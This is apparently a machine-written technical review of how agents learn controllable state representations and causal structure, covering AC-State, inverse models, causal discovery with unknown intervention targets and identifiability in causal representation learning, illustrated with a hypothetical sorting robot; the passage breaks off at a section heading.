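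On the ring, looking three steps ahead is enough to tell opposite stations apart. If a cart that moves at random starts at station 1 and is at station 4 three steps later, its first command must have been clockwise or anticlockwise, with equal probability. If it is back at station 1, the most likely first command is "stay", with probability 3/7. An encoder that gives stations 1 and 4 the same code makes these two cases indistinguishable, so the first command is harder to predict.

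Lamb and colleagues offer a proof that, with unlimited data, AC-State recovers exactly the endogenous state. It assumes that:

- there are finitely many endogenous states, and actions have certain results in them;
- the agent can get from any of these states to any other within D steps, which rules out breaking anything for good;
- the agent tries every action in every state, and chooses its actions without regard to the noise.

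They then ran the robot arm for six hours, or 14,000 moves, beside a television, flashing lights, toy drinking birds and people walking past. AC-State's codes identified the arm's position with 99.83% accuracy, compared with 86.75% for the one-step inverse model. The accuracy was 20.82% for an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce the whole image, because its codes were filled with details of the background.

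### Where looking ahead falls short

Lamb and colleagues wrongly assumed in their proof that looking D steps ahead would always be enough. In *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need*, Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024) found worlds where that is not enough.

One of them amounts to a hub with two loops. The left loop passes through two rooms and the right loop passes through one. At the hub, the command decides which loop the robot takes. In the rooms, every command moves it to the next stop on the loop. The longest necessary trip is three steps, from the right-hand room through the hub to the second room on the left, so D is 3. AC-State is forced to separate the right-hand room from the second room on the left only if the robot could reach either one from the same starting point in the same number of steps. The hub is such a point, but only at four steps, so AC-State merges the two rooms when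 K is 3.

If each loop has two rooms, no value of K helps. The robot returns to the hub every third step, so it can never reach the first and second rooms of a loop in the same number of steps. AC-State therefore gives both rooms the same code, and the resulting map does not show whether the next step leads to the hub.

Levine and colleagues' repair, ACDF, looks up to 2D² + D steps ahead, which is 21 when D is 3. They prove that this is enough if any number of steps is. ACDF also adds a forward model that predicts the next code from the current code and the action. If two rooms of a loop shared a code, the same command would sometimes lead to the hub and sometimes not, so the forward model would make errors until the encoder gave them different codes. In a maze with this kind of fixed rhythm, AC-State learned a usable encoder in 1 of 20 training runs and ACDF in 19. In an ordinary maze, both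 succeeded in all 20.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Levine and colleagues call the failures "edge cases", since AC-State works with K equal to D if even one situation has an action that changes nothing. The sorting room has several such situations, such as pressing command 3 when the gripper is already open. The ring without a stay command has none. The cart switches between odd and even stations at every step whatever it does, so AC-State can never separate station 1 from station 4. But the cart cannot control whether it is at an odd or an even station at a given time, so an encoder that keeps only what the cart controls should merge the two stations. Merging them is a mistake only if the cart has a stay command.

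Getting the agent to ignore the noise while it collects data is harder. Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, found that AC-State's codes also capture noise if the policy that collects the data reacts to it even partly. They propose using empowerment to choose the actions. Their agent learns a set of skills, each a different way of behaving, and a classifier predicts from the first and last observations which skill the agent used. The agent earns an internal reward when the classifier is right, so it looks for skills with clearly different results. Reacting to the radio would not make the results easier to distinguish, and Bastankhah and colleagues prove that at least one optimal set of skills ignores such noise. In three simulated environments with added noise, the learned codes varied roughly a thousand times more with the features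 that mattered for control than with the noise.

Other recent work builds inverse models into world models that learn from images. These world models often predict codes instead of pixels, and a known problem is that the encoder can give every image the same code, which makes the next code trivial to predict and the model useless. Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, prevent this by adding a one-step inverse model, because a constant code would contain no information about the action. In a test with one dot that the agent moved and another that drifted by itself, the codes tracked the first dot but not the second. In a simulated cube-moving task, planning with the model succeeded 84% of the time, against 59% for a model that avoided constant codes by forcing its codes into a bell-shaped distribution. The two models did about equally well on three simpler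 tasks.

A one-step inverse model with forward prediction would still merge opposite stations on the ring, because a ring of three stations is as predictable as a ring of six. Ivashkov and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs for multi-step methods do not apply to their setting, and suggest multi-step versions as future work. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (2026) describes a multi-step version in which the model is trained to recover the entire sequence of actions from the first and last codes.

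### Learning from video

The methods described so far need a record of the agent's actions, which most video lacks, so some systems infer the actions as well. Ivashkov and colleagues cite two from 2024, LAPO and DynaMo, which use a learned inverse model to extract "latent actions" from demonstrations. Usually, the inverse model takes two successive frames and produces a code, and a forward model predicts the second frame from the first frame and the code. The code must be short because a long one could simply contain the second frame.

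Suppose the sorting robot watches a video of an identical robot at work. It might learn five codes, for a crate arriving, the gripper closing, the gripper opening, a crate leaving, and no change. It still would not know which of its own commands produces which code, so it has to try them and see which code the inverse model assigns to each result. Trying commands 1, 2, 4, 2 and 3 in that order is enough to see every command take effect. The robot does not know this order, though. It also cannot rely on a fixed dictionary from codes to commands, because command 4 makes a crate leave only when the robot is holding one. But after watching the video, it no longer has to learn from its own trials how crates and grippers behave.

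A more serious difficulty is that the video does not label which changes the robot caused. The forward model has to predict the whole next frame, so a code for "the hatch jams" or "the radio comes on" is as useful to it as a code for "the gripper closes". If there are only a few codes and the radio has a large, bright display, some of the codes may represent changes in the radio. An ordinary inverse model can ignore the radio only because it is trained to predict the true actions. A system that learns from video needs at least some recorded actions, or trials of its own, to do the same.

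### Controllable is not the same as relevant

Even a perfect filter for controllability would leave the sorting robot unable to do its job. The filter keeps only the four combinations of crate and gripper states. To earn its reward, the robot must also know whether the hatch is jammed, so it needs the eight groups that bisimulation found. If the hatch is jammed half the time, a robot that cannot tell when it is jammed loses half the crates it pushes.

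Researchers in this field define controllability differently, and some definitions are broad enough to include the hatch after all. Lamb and colleagues count anything that affects the agent's control, such as an obstacle in the arm's way. Bastankhah and colleagues separate features the agent controls, features it does not control but that affect the ones it does, and features irrelevant to control. One of their examples is a door that may be locked, which resembles a hatch that may be jammed.

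Whether the wider definition helps depends on the robot's sensors. With the robot's current six readings, the hatch counts as irrelevant to control because it affects neither the gripper nor whether the crate is within reach. If the robot also had a camera on the floor by the hatch, its readings would show where the crate ended up, which depends on the hatch, so a good filter should keep the hatch. But Lamb and colleagues' proof requires everything in the retained state to change in a fixed way, as does Bastankhah and colleagues' proof that their codes keep every feature relevant to control. A hatch that jams by chance does not meet that condition.

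An agent may also be able to control features that don't matter to its task. If the radio obeyed a fifth command instead of playing at random, empowerment in the first row of the table would rise from 1.58 bits to 2, and an inverse model would have to track the radio, but the number of deliveries would not increase. Salge and colleagues concede that an agent that maximises empowerment will not seek out a goal where its empowerment is low.

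An obvious fix is to have the encoder predict reward as well as actions. If half of all pushes fail because of a jam, a model that ignores the hatch can do no better than predict a reward of 0.5 for every push, which gives an average squared error of 0.25. A model that includes the hatch can predict the reward without error, so the encoder keeps it. This works only once the agent starts receiving rewards. A sorting robot that presses commands at random pushes a crate on about one step in twenty, so it would soon receive some. On the combination lock, an agent may make many thousands of attempts without a reward, and Efroni and colleagues attribute bisimulation's failure there to this lack of reward. Predicting only the immediate reward also misses early warnings. If a pressure gauge dropped a few steps before each jam, its reading would not help predict the present reward, and the encoder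 would keep it only if it also had to predict later rewards or the hatch itself.

Efroni and colleagues use the filter to explore, not to make the final decision. PPE first finds a way to reach every endogenous state. If the reward depends on exogenous features, a second algorithm then learns the policy from the full observations, and the number of attempts it needs still does not grow with the number of exogenous states. In the sorting room, the robot would learn how to get hold of a crate through PPE, then learn to look at the hatch before letting go in the second stage. This approach seems better when rewards are rare, since it doesn't rely on the filter to determine which features matter.

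Ivashkov and colleagues accept that their model may discard information that later tasks need, and consider this "a feature rather than a bug". *CF-JEPA* (2026) instead uses an inverse model to divide the code into a controllable and an uncontrollable part, and reports better robustness than with the standard inverse loss. The uncontrollable part could then keep information about the hatch until a reward made it useful. It could also keep information about the live animal, which reward prediction would never recover.

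## How do experiments reveal cause and effect when the agent does not know what each action changes?

Suppose the robot already has the right variables, such as the crate and the lamp, and only the arrows between them are missing. A crate is within reach half the time. The lamp now has a loose connection, so it matches the crate 90% of the time instead of always. A robot that only watches will record these frequencies:

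| | Lamp lit | Lamp dark |
|---|---|---|
| Crate within reach | 45% | 5% |
| No crate | 5% | 45% |

If the crate controls the lamp, the numbers come from a crate that is there half the time and a lamp that copies it with 90% accuracy. If the lamp controls the conveyor, they come from a lamp that is lit half the time and a conveyor that obeys it with 90% accuracy. Both explanations give the same four numbers, so more watching can't favour either. Forcing one of the variables can:

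| | If the crate affects the lamp | If the lamp affects the crate |
|---|---|---|
| Force the lamp on: chance of a crate | 50% | 90% |
| Force a crate into place: chance that the lamp is lit | 90% | 50% |

A technician who tried this would find 50% and 90%, so the arrow runs from the crate to the lamp. In symbols, P(crate | lamp = lit) is 90% but P(crate | do(lamp = lit)) is 50%. Bareinboim and colleagues call a probability without the "do" associational and one with it interventional.

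### Graphs that fit the same observations

Now add a bell that matches the lamp 90% of the time. Three graphs fit what the robot sees:

- crate → lamp → bell
- crate ← lamp → bell
- crate ← lamp ← bell

In all three graphs, the crate and the bell tend to go together, but they are conditionally independent given the lamp: once the robot knows whether the lamp is lit, seeing the crate doesn't help it predict the bell. Two graphs without loops are Markov equivalent if they imply the same conditional independences (Ni, 2026, *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*). The graph crate → lamp ← bell is not equivalent to the other three, because in it the crate and the bell are unrelated until the robot looks at the lamp. If the lamp is lit and there is no crate, for example, the bell may be the reason.

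A variable with two arrows pointing into it is called a collider. Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl showed in 1990 that two graphs are Markov equivalent exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes are not directly connected. By this test, the 25 possible loop-free graphs on three variables fall into 11 groups. *N − 1 Experiments Suffice to Determine the Causal Relations Among N Variables* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2004) lists these groups in full.

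The differences between graphs in a group matter to anyone choosing an action. If the graph is crate → lamp → bell, bringing a crate makes the bell more likely to ring. In the other two graphs, it has no effect on the bell.

Observation alone can sometimes settle the direction of cause and effect if the observer makes stronger assumptions. Ni reviews several. If every effect is linear and the random noise does not follow a normal distribution, the data can reveal every arrow. The same is true if the noise is normal and has the same variance for every variable, because the variable that varies least has no causes among the others. But the equal-variance assumption depends on the units. Changing one reading from metres to centimetres multiplies its variance by 10,000 without changing what causes what.

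### How many experiments are enough?

An experimenter who can choose which variables to randomise needs few experiments. Eight variables allow more than 780 billion loop-free causal graphs, but seven experiments are enough to find the right one, even if each randomises only one variable. Eberhardt and colleagues prove that N − 1 experiments are enough for N variables when N is above 2, and that no strategy can guarantee finding the graph with fewer. The last variable doesn't have to be randomised, because the experiments on the others have already tested every possible arrow to or from it.

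*On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (2005), by the same researchers, shows that randomising several variables at once further reduces the number of experiments needed. An experiment can reveal the direction of an arrow between two variables only if it randomises one and leaves the other alone. If it randomises neither, it can show whether they are connected, but if it randomises both, it shows nothing about that pair.

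An experimenter can test eight variables by labelling them 000 to 111 in binary. In experiment 1, the experimenter randomises the four variables whose first digit is 1, and experiments 2 and 3 do the same for the second and third digits. Any two labels differ in at least one digit, so for every pair, at least one experiment randomises one variable and not the other, which tests whether the first affects the second. The only difficulty is variable 111, which is randomised in every experiment. If it doesn't affect some other variable, the experimenter cannot tell whether the other variable affects it or the two are unconnected. The experimenter can find out by adding a fourth round in which nothing is randomised and the variables are only observed.

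| Variables randomised per experiment | Experiments needed in the worst case | For N = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| one | N − 1 | 7 |
| at most k, where k is less than N/2 | (N/k − 1) + (N/2k) log₂ k | 5, if k = 2 |
| any number | log₂ N + 1, rounded down | 4 |

The sorting room has seven variables, counting the reward, so the experimenter can leave out label 111 and needs only three experiments. But these results assume unlimited data, no feedback loops and no hidden common causes. They also assume that the experimenter decides which variables to randomise. The sorting robot cannot decide this because it does not know which variables its commands disturb.

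### Looking for what stays the same

Biologists have the same problem when a gene-editing tool such as CRISPR alters genes other than the intended one. An action's targets are the variables it affects directly, and an action whose targets are unknown is called an unknown-target intervention. A hard intervention stops a target's usual causes from affecting it, as when the technician forces the lamp on. A soft intervention changes how the target responds to its causes but still lets them affect it.

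A command that does not act on a variable directly leaves unchanged how that variable responds to its direct causes. For example, suppose a command makes a crate present 80% of the time instead of 50%. The robot doesn't know this and records only the following:

| | Without the command | With the command |
|---|---|---|
| Crate within reach | 50% | 80% |
| Lamp lit | 50% | 74% |
| Lamp lit when there is a crate | 90% | 90% |
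| Lamp lit when there is no crate | 10% | 10% |
| Crate present when the lamp is lit | 90% | 97% |
| Crate present when the lamp is dark | 10% | 31% |

If the crate affects the lamp, the command only has to change how often crates arrive. If the lamp affects the crate, the command has to change both how often the lamp is lit and how the crate responds to it. The first explanation is simpler because the command has only one target, and it specifies both that target and which object affects the other.

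*Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts* (Mooij, Magliacane and Claassen, 2016) turns this comparison into an ordinary search for causal arrows. It adds a variable that records which command the agent used, pools all the data, and runs a standard search method on the enlarged set of variables. An arrow from the command to the crate means that the crate is a target. In the example, the command is correlated with the lamp being lit, but the correlation disappears once the robot takes the crate into account, so the command affects the lamp only through the crate.

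The robot should choose commands at random when testing them, but it can still misinterpret the result. Mooij and colleagues describe an experimenter who flips a coin to decide which plants get sugar dissolved in water, while the others get nothing. The watered plants grow better. If the records mention only the sugar, the experimenter will wrongly conclude that sugar makes plants grow. The robot avoids this mistake if it records "command 1 pressed" and makes no assumption about what command 1 does.

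### A search over three variables

Squires, Wang and Uhler (2019), in *Permutation-Based Causal Structure Learning with Unknown Intervention Targets*, search for the arrows and the targets together. Their algorithm, UT-IGSP, goes through possible orders of the variables, from causes to effects. For each order it does the following:

1. It draws an arrow from an earlier variable to a later one if the two are still related given all the other variables that come before the later one.
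2. It checks whether each variable responds to its direct causes in the same way with and without the command. Any variable that does not counts as a target.
3. It adds the number of arrows to the number of targets. Lower scores are better.

Take the crate, the lamp and the bell, with the command that raises the frequency of crates to 80%. Suppose the search starts from a poor order, with the bell first:

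| Order | Arrows | Targets | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| bell, crate, lamp | bell → crate, bell → lamp, crate → lamp | bell, crate | 5 |
| crate, bell, lamp | crate → bell, crate → lamp, bell → lamp | crate | 4 |
| crate, lamp, bell | crate → lamp, lamp → bell | crate | 3 |

Each move reverses one arrow. The algorithm considers reversing an arrow only if the two variables it connects have the same direct causes, ignoring the arrow itself. In the third row, only crate → lamp qualifies. Reversing it would make both the lamp and the crate targets and raise the score to 4, so the search stops at the third row, which has the correct graph and target.

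A single command does not always reveal the direction of every causal link. If a command disturbed only the bell, neither the crate nor the lamp would change, so the robot could not tell which of the two affects the other. It would need another command that acted on one of them.

Squires and colleagues prove that, given unlimited data and certain assumptions, an agent that does not know its interventions' targets, the variables they directly change, can learn as much about the causal graph as one that does. They tested their algorithm, UT-IGSP, on 100 random graphs of 20 variables, where each of five interventions had one known target and up to three unknown ones. UT-IGSP recovered the graphs better than two methods that considered only the known targets. They also applied it to measurements of signalling proteins in human immune cells, where it did about as well without the list of targets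 as with it.

### Changes that cancel out

The proof assumes faithfulness, meaning that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph and not from effects that happen to cancel. When the targets are unknown, this assumption must also cover comparisons between commands, so that disturbing a variable always produces a detectable change in the data.

Suppose a different command loosens the lamp's connection further, so that the lamp matches the crate only 60% of the time. The lamp is still lit half the time, because it is now off more often when a crate is present and on more often when one is absent. The data fit an explanation in which the crate affects the lamp and the command targets the lamp. They fit equally well if the lamp affects the crate and the command targets the crate. Both explanations have one arrow and one target, and no further data from this command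 can separate them.

A robot that knew the command acted on the lamp could tell whether the lamp affects the crate. If it does, disturbing the lamp would not change how the crate responds to it, so the match would stay at 90%. *Causal Network Learning from Multiple Interventions of Unknown Manipulated Targets* (2016) also points out that a causal graph can be identifiable when the intervention's target is known but not when it is unknown.

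Such exact ties are rare. If crates were present 70% of the time, the command would reduce how often the lamp is lit from 66% to 54%. But some systems cancel changes by design. A thermostat keeps a room at the same temperature in any weather, so the weather can look irrelevant to the room's temperature.

The robot also has trouble when two features always match. In the original sorting room, the lamp always matches the crate, so the robot can't tell which one a bell responds to until some command changes one without the other.

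Near ties are more common than exact ties, and resolving them takes a lot of data. If a command raised the frequency of crates only from 50% to 55%, the lamp would respond to the crate as before, but the chance of a crate would rise from 10% to 12% when the lamp is dark and from 90% to 92% when it is lit. The robot would need several thousand presses to detect these changes reliably. Until then, it could not rule out that the lamp affects the crate.

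### Hidden common causes

A hidden variable can lead the robot to draw a causal arrow in the wrong place. Suppose a timer that the robot cannot see is on half the time. Whenever it is on, a crate arrives and the lamp lights, and neither happens otherwise. The crate and the lamp have no effect on each other. The robot has a command that puts a crate in place 80% of the time, whether or not the timer is on.

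With the command, the lamp is still lit half the time, but it no longer matches the crate. If the robot assumes that nothing is hidden, the arrow crate → lamp requires the command to have two targets, since both the frequency of crates and the lamp's response to them have changed, while lamp → crate requires only one. The robot therefore concludes that the lamp causes crates to appear, and it may waste time looking for a way to switch the lamp on.

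*Causal Discovery from Soft Interventions with Unknown Targets* (Jaber, Kocaoglu and colleagues, 2020) avoids this error by allowing for hidden causes from the beginning. Its algorithm compares every pair of datasets and adds a marker to the graph for whatever differs between them. It first connects the marker to every variable, then removes the connection to any variable that behaves the same in both datasets once the right set of other variables is taken into account. In the timer example, the marker stays connected to the crate but not to the lamp, so the algorithm infers that the crate does not affect the lamp. The data cannot show whether the lamp affects the crate or something hidden affects both, so the algorithm leaves that open.

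The algorithm can compare one command with another, so it does not need data from a period when the agent did nothing. Jaber and colleagues prove that it finds everything such comparisons can establish about the graph. When there are no hidden common causes, their test for whether two explanations are equivalent closely resembles Verma and Pearl's. The graphs, with the markers included, must connect the same pairs of nodes and have the same colliders.

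Not knowing a command's targets is a bigger problem when there are hidden causes. Suppose the crate affects the lamp, a hidden timer affects both, and a command acts only on the crate. Jaber and colleagues show that data from a case like this can also fit a world in which the lamp affects the crate and the command acts on both. If the robot knew that the command acted only on the crate, it could rule out the second world, where such a command would not change how often the lamp is lit.

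### Loops and unreliable actions

Most of these methods also assume that the graph has no loops. Mooij and colleagues give the example of a car in which the engine drives the wheels on the way uphill and the wheels drive the engine on the way downhill. Neither situation contains a loop, but a single graph that covers both does. Their framework can handle loops if the method it runs on the pooled data can. *SCOUT* (2026) learns graphs with loops from soft interventions with unknown targets, but leaves hidden common causes to future work.

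Another difficulty is that a robot's command can add a direct cause. If the robot does nothing, whether a crate is within reach depends on whether one was there a moment ago. Command 1 brings a crate only if the gripper is open, so under that command, whether a crate is within reach also depends on the gripper. This adds an arrow from the gripper to the crate, which neither a hard nor a soft intervention does. *Bayesian causal discovery from unknown general interventions* (2023) covers actions that change a variable's direct causes in this way.

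The same action may also affect different variables each time. In *Causal Discovery under Off-Target Interventions*, Choo, Shiragur and Uhler (2024) study how many attempts an agent then needs. If a command disturbs the crate 90% of the time and the lamp 90% of the time, independently, it disturbs exactly one of them in 18% of attempts. The agent must disturb one without the other to learn the causal direction between them, so it should expect to need five or six attempts. Their algorithm's expected number of attempts exceeds a worst-case benchmark by at most a factor that grows slowly with the number of variables. But they assume that the agent knows these probabilities beforehand and can see what each attempt disturbed, and the sorting robot has neither kind of information.

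An agent may not need to learn the whole causal graph just to find out what its commands act on. *Test-Time Learning of Causal Structure from Interventional Data* (2026) describes a 2022 method, PreDITEr, that estimates the commands' targets without learning all the arrows in the graph. Methods built for large numbers of variables often assume the targets are known. *PACER* (2026) makes this assumption and only outlines how it might learn the targets.

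### A test with real equipment

In *Mixed-Integer Programming for Causal Discovery with Unknown Hard-Intervention Targets*, Xu, Taeb and colleagues (2026) tested their method on a tunnel fitted with coloured lights and sensors. Like UT-IGSP, the method penalizes each arrow and each target, but it also measures how well each explanation fits the data and can often prove that no other explanation scores better.

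The tunnel had ten variables: the brightness of the red, green and blue lights, and seven sensor readings. A program made the green light depend on the red one and the blue light on the green one. In each of three further datasets, it controlled one of the lights independently of the others. The method's input identified the undisturbed baseline dataset, but not which light the program had disturbed in each of the others.

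From 40,000 measurements, the method recovered all 23 arrows in the reference graph, 2 from the program and 21 from the physics of the tunnel. It added 4 false arrows at its best setting, while UT-IGSP added at least 7. This is good evidence that an agent can recover a causal graph from real measurements without knowing which variables its actions change, though the system was built for such tests. The method assumes linear effects, normally distributed noise and no hidden common causes. In simulations with 20 or 30 variables and many arrows, it typically took more than an hour per graph.

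## What if the agent must also work out what the variables are?

The methods for finding causal arrows start from a list of variables, such as the crate, the lamp and the bell, but a robot with a camera has no such list. An image of only 64 by 64 pixels has 4,096 pixels, and one crate sliding across the view changes hundreds of them. Causal representation learning tries to recover both the hidden variables behind such observations and the causal graph that connects them.

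Whether the agent can work out the variables depends on whether they are identifiable. A hidden quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its value, apart from stated ambiguities. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives the example of a computer that simulates a coin. It draws a number from a bell-shaped distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is zero or more. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives heads 69% of the time, and so does a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 4. Unlimited tosses would therefore determine the ratio μ/σ but not μ itself.

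### Two variables that watching cannot separate

Suppose the camera's image depends on only two things, the crate's position on a belt and the radio's volume, which appears on a display. The two are independent, and each is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. An unknown smooth function turns them into an image without losing any information. The robot looks for two independent numbers that account for the images, which is called nonlinear independent component analysis, or nonlinear ICA.

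The trouble is that many pairs of independent numbers account for the images equally well. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, describe a standard recipe for making a false pair:

1. Convert each value to a bell-shaped scale, so that 0.50 becomes 0 and 0.84 becomes 1.
2. Replace the two results, a and b, with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2.
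3. Convert these back to the scale from 0 to 1.

| Crate position | Radio volume | False number 1 | False number 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.50 |

The false numbers are also spread evenly between 0 and 1 and independent of each other, because the sum and difference of two independent bell-shaped variables with equal spread are independent. But neither is the crate or the radio, and sliding the crate from 0.16 to 0.84 changes both. Other mixtures in step 2 give other pairs. *Nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1999) proved that there are always infinitely many solutions if nothing restricts the mixing function.

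Another recipe, the Darmois construction, is even cruder. It takes the brightness of one pixel as the first variable. The second variable is the rank of another pixel's brightness among all images in which the first pixel has the same brightness. The two variables are independent by construction, but the recipe treats a pixel's brightness as one of the causes of the scene.

If the mixing is linear, ICA works as long as at most one of the hidden variables has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, because the shapes of the other distributions then identify the true variables. These shapes can't identify the variables when the mixing is nonlinear, because step 1 turns any smooth distribution into a Gaussian one.

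### What a change of conditions adds

Suppose in a second session the crate's position varies twice as widely on the bell-shaped scale, while the radio behaves as before. The true variables are still independent, but the two false numbers now have a correlation of 0.6 on that scale, so the robot can reject them. Each new session adds another test that a candidate pair must pass.

Hyvärinen and colleagues sketch a proof for any number of independent variables. In session τ, the log-probability of an image x is:

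log p_τ(x) = Σ [ bᵢ(sᵢ) + λ_τ,ᵢ qᵢ(sᵢ) ] + log |det J(x)|

Here sᵢ is the value of hidden variable i, bᵢ and qᵢ are fixed functions, and λ_τ,ᵢ is a number that changes from session to session. The last term measures how much the unknown mixing stretches or squeezes the space around x. Only the λ's differ between sessions, so subtracting session 0 removes the last term, which was the main obstacle:

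log p_τ(x) − log p₀(x) = Σ (λ_τ,ᵢ − λ₀,ᵢ) qᵢ(sᵢ) + a constant

The robot can estimate the left-hand side from its images. If it has more sessions than hidden variables, and the sessions differ enough, it can solve these equations for the qᵢ up to a linear mixture. Ordinary ICA then undoes the mixture. The robot learns qᵢ(sᵢ) rather than sᵢ itself. For example, if a variable has a bell-shaped distribution and only its spread changes between sessions, qᵢ is the square, so the robot learns how far the crate is from the middle of the belt but not on which side.

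These variables are independent, but causal representation learning must also allow for variables that affect each other, as when a crate switches on a lamp. In 2022, Johann Brehmer and colleagues proved that pairs of observations from before and after an intervention can be enough to identify them, even if nobody records what the intervention changed. In their setting, everything the intervention doesn't affect stays the same within a pair, including the random noise. BISCUIT, which Phillip Lippe and colleagues published in 2023, learns from an agent's own interactions. It assumes that each hidden variable behaves in one of two ways, depending on whether the agent is interacting with it. The agent doesn't need to know which variables it is affecting.

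### Freezing several variables at once

Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, reduce the number of conditions to about log d for d hidden variables. Their model has two equations:

Z = AᵀZ + ν

X = BZ

Z lists the hidden variables, A contains the strengths of the arrows between them, and ν is independent noise. X lists the pixels of the camera image. Each hidden variable contributes a picture, a column of B, scaled by the variable's value, and the image is the sum of these pictures. An intervention holds each variable it targets at a constant value. The robot knows which session each image comes from, but not which variables were held constant in that session.

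To fit this model, let the six features of the sorting room come in degrees. Four sessions can separate them:

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crate's distance | frozen | frozen | varies | varies |
| Gripper's opening | frozen | varies | frozen | varies |
| Hatch's opening | frozen | varies | varies | frozen |
| Lamp's brightness | varies | frozen | frozen | varies |
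| Radio's volume | varies | frozen | varies | frozen |
| Animal's movement | varies | varies | frozen | frozen |

The images in each session vary in only three independent ways. Sessions 3 and 4 share exactly one of these, the crate's picture, so comparing them isolates that column of B. Other pairs isolate the other five columns. The method also uses these overlaps to work out which variables were frozen in each session.

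The robot finds the arrows using undisturbed data at two noise levels. It looks for combinations of variables that are uncorrelated at both levels. These combinations are the separate noises. If the lamp's brightness is twice the crate's reading plus noise, one combination is the crate's reading alone and the other is the lamp's brightness minus twice the crate's reading. Computing the lamp's noise requires the crate's reading, so the arrow runs from the crate to the lamp.

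Lee and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the graph, the variables, their pictures and the targets, except for the variables' order and scale. They assume that each variable's noise changes by a different factor between the two levels. They also assume that, for any two variables, some session freezes one but not the other, and some session does the reverse. Ten sessions can meet this second condition for 252 variables, and twenty can meet it for 184,756. If each intervention had a single target, the number of sessions would have to grow in proportion to the number of variables.

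The error in the pictures is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images, so halving it takes about four times as many images. An earlier guarantee for single-target interventions would require sixteen times as many. The paper's main text contains proofs but no experiments. The model also describes a camera poorly, because a crate that moves left disappears from one place and appears in another, and may hide the lamp behind it. A weighted sum doesn't describe either effect. The sorting robot also has no command that freezes the hatch, the radio or the animal. If nothing else freezes them either, their pictures appear in every session, and comparing sessions can't separate them.

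### Unknown nonlinear mixing

Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, allow any smooth mixing that loses no information. In session u, the model is:

X = g(Z)

Zᵢ = fᵢ⁽ᵘ⁾(direct causes of Zᵢ) + noise

The noise is bell-shaped. The functions fᵢ and the noise can change between sessions, but the graph and the mixing g stay the same. The changes can be soft interventions, affect several variables at once, and have unknown targets.

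The method finds the direction of the arrows from the curvature of the log-probability. In the chain crate → lamp → bell, the bell has no effects and its noise is Gaussian, so the log-probability has the same curvature everywhere in the bell's direction. The curvature varies in the lamp's direction because the lamp affects the bell through a curved function. The robot can therefore identify the bell as the end of the chain, set it aside and repeat the test on the remaining variables. If every function were a straight line, all the curvatures would be constant and the test would fail. This theorem therefore excludes the purely linear worlds that Lee and colleagues designed theirs for.

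Under the theorem, the robot recovers the whole graph, but some variables may remain mixed with their causes. A learned variable can depend on the true variable and on its "surrounding parents", the direct causes that also directly affect everything the variable affects. In the chain, the crate has no causes, and the lamp's only cause doesn't directly affect the bell, so the robot recovers both without mixing. The bell affects nothing, so the lamp counts as its surrounding parent. If the bell's loudness is a function of the lamp's brightness plus noise, then loudness minus brightness is also a function of brightness plus the same noise. Both fit the model in every session, so the robot can't tell which is the true variable.

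The drawback is that the method needs more sessions. The paper's formula gives at least 14 for the three-variable chain, 32 for a six-variable chain, and 82 if all six variables are directly connected to one another. Ng and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, on two three-variable graphs. It found the correct graph both times, but the last variable came out mixed with a direct cause, as the theorem allows.

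### On-off variables

*Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (Zhang, Wang and Gu, 2026) needs no interventions, because its hidden variables are yes-or-no. Such variables can't be blended smoothly the way the crate and the radio can. A false description of six of them can only shuffle their 64 combinations.

Conditions on how the variables affect the readings rule out most of the shuffles. Each variable must affect at least three readings, and it must not affect every reading that another variable affects. For example, a robot might replace "the lamp is lit" and "the radio is on" with "the lamp is lit" and "exactly one of the two is on". It would then need both new variables to work out what the radio's display shows. The second variable would affect only the display's pixels, and the lamp variable would affect all of those as well as the lamp's own, which the second condition forbids.

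Zhang and colleagues prove that, except for a negligible set of parameter values, only the order of the variables and the direction of the arrows that passive data can never orient remain undetermined. The proof also requires every combination of values to occur. In the original sorting room, a lit lamp never appears without a crate, so the theorem doesn't apply. One variable for "crate and lamp" would explain the images as well as two separate variables.

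### A variable without a name

Researchers describe what these theorems leave open with phrases such as "up to permutation and scaling". Permutation means that the order of the learned variables is arbitrary. The robot may find that variable 4 switches on whenever variable 2 does, but it cannot learn from the data that variable 4 is called a lamp. Scaling means that the unit is arbitrary too, so a distance of two metres might come out as 0.3 or −17.

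| Result | Hidden variables and mixing | Data | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyvärinen and colleagues | independent variables, unknown smooth mixing | more sessions than variables | order, and a separate transformation of each variable |
| Lee and colleagues | linear effects, linear mixing | about log d sessions that freeze variables, plus undisturbed data | order and scale |
| Ng and colleagues | curved effects, unknown smooth mixing | many sessions with varied changes | order, a transformation of each variable, and mixing with surrounding parents |
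| Zhang and colleagues | yes-or-no variables, restricted links to the readings | one passive dataset | order, and the direction of some arrows |

Learning a variable only up to an unknown transformation leaves more undetermined than learning it up to an unknown scale. If the robot learns the cube of a distance, equal changes in its variable no longer correspond to equal changes in distance. Zhang and colleagues argue that the numerical values of continuous hidden variables therefore have no stable meaning, and a threshold such as "close enough to grip" has to come from somewhere else.

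None of the theorems ranks the variables by importance. A robot that recovered all six features of the sorting room perfectly would have both the animal and the radio on its list, as unnamed variables. It would need further experience to learn which variables affect its reward.

### Results on simulated and real data

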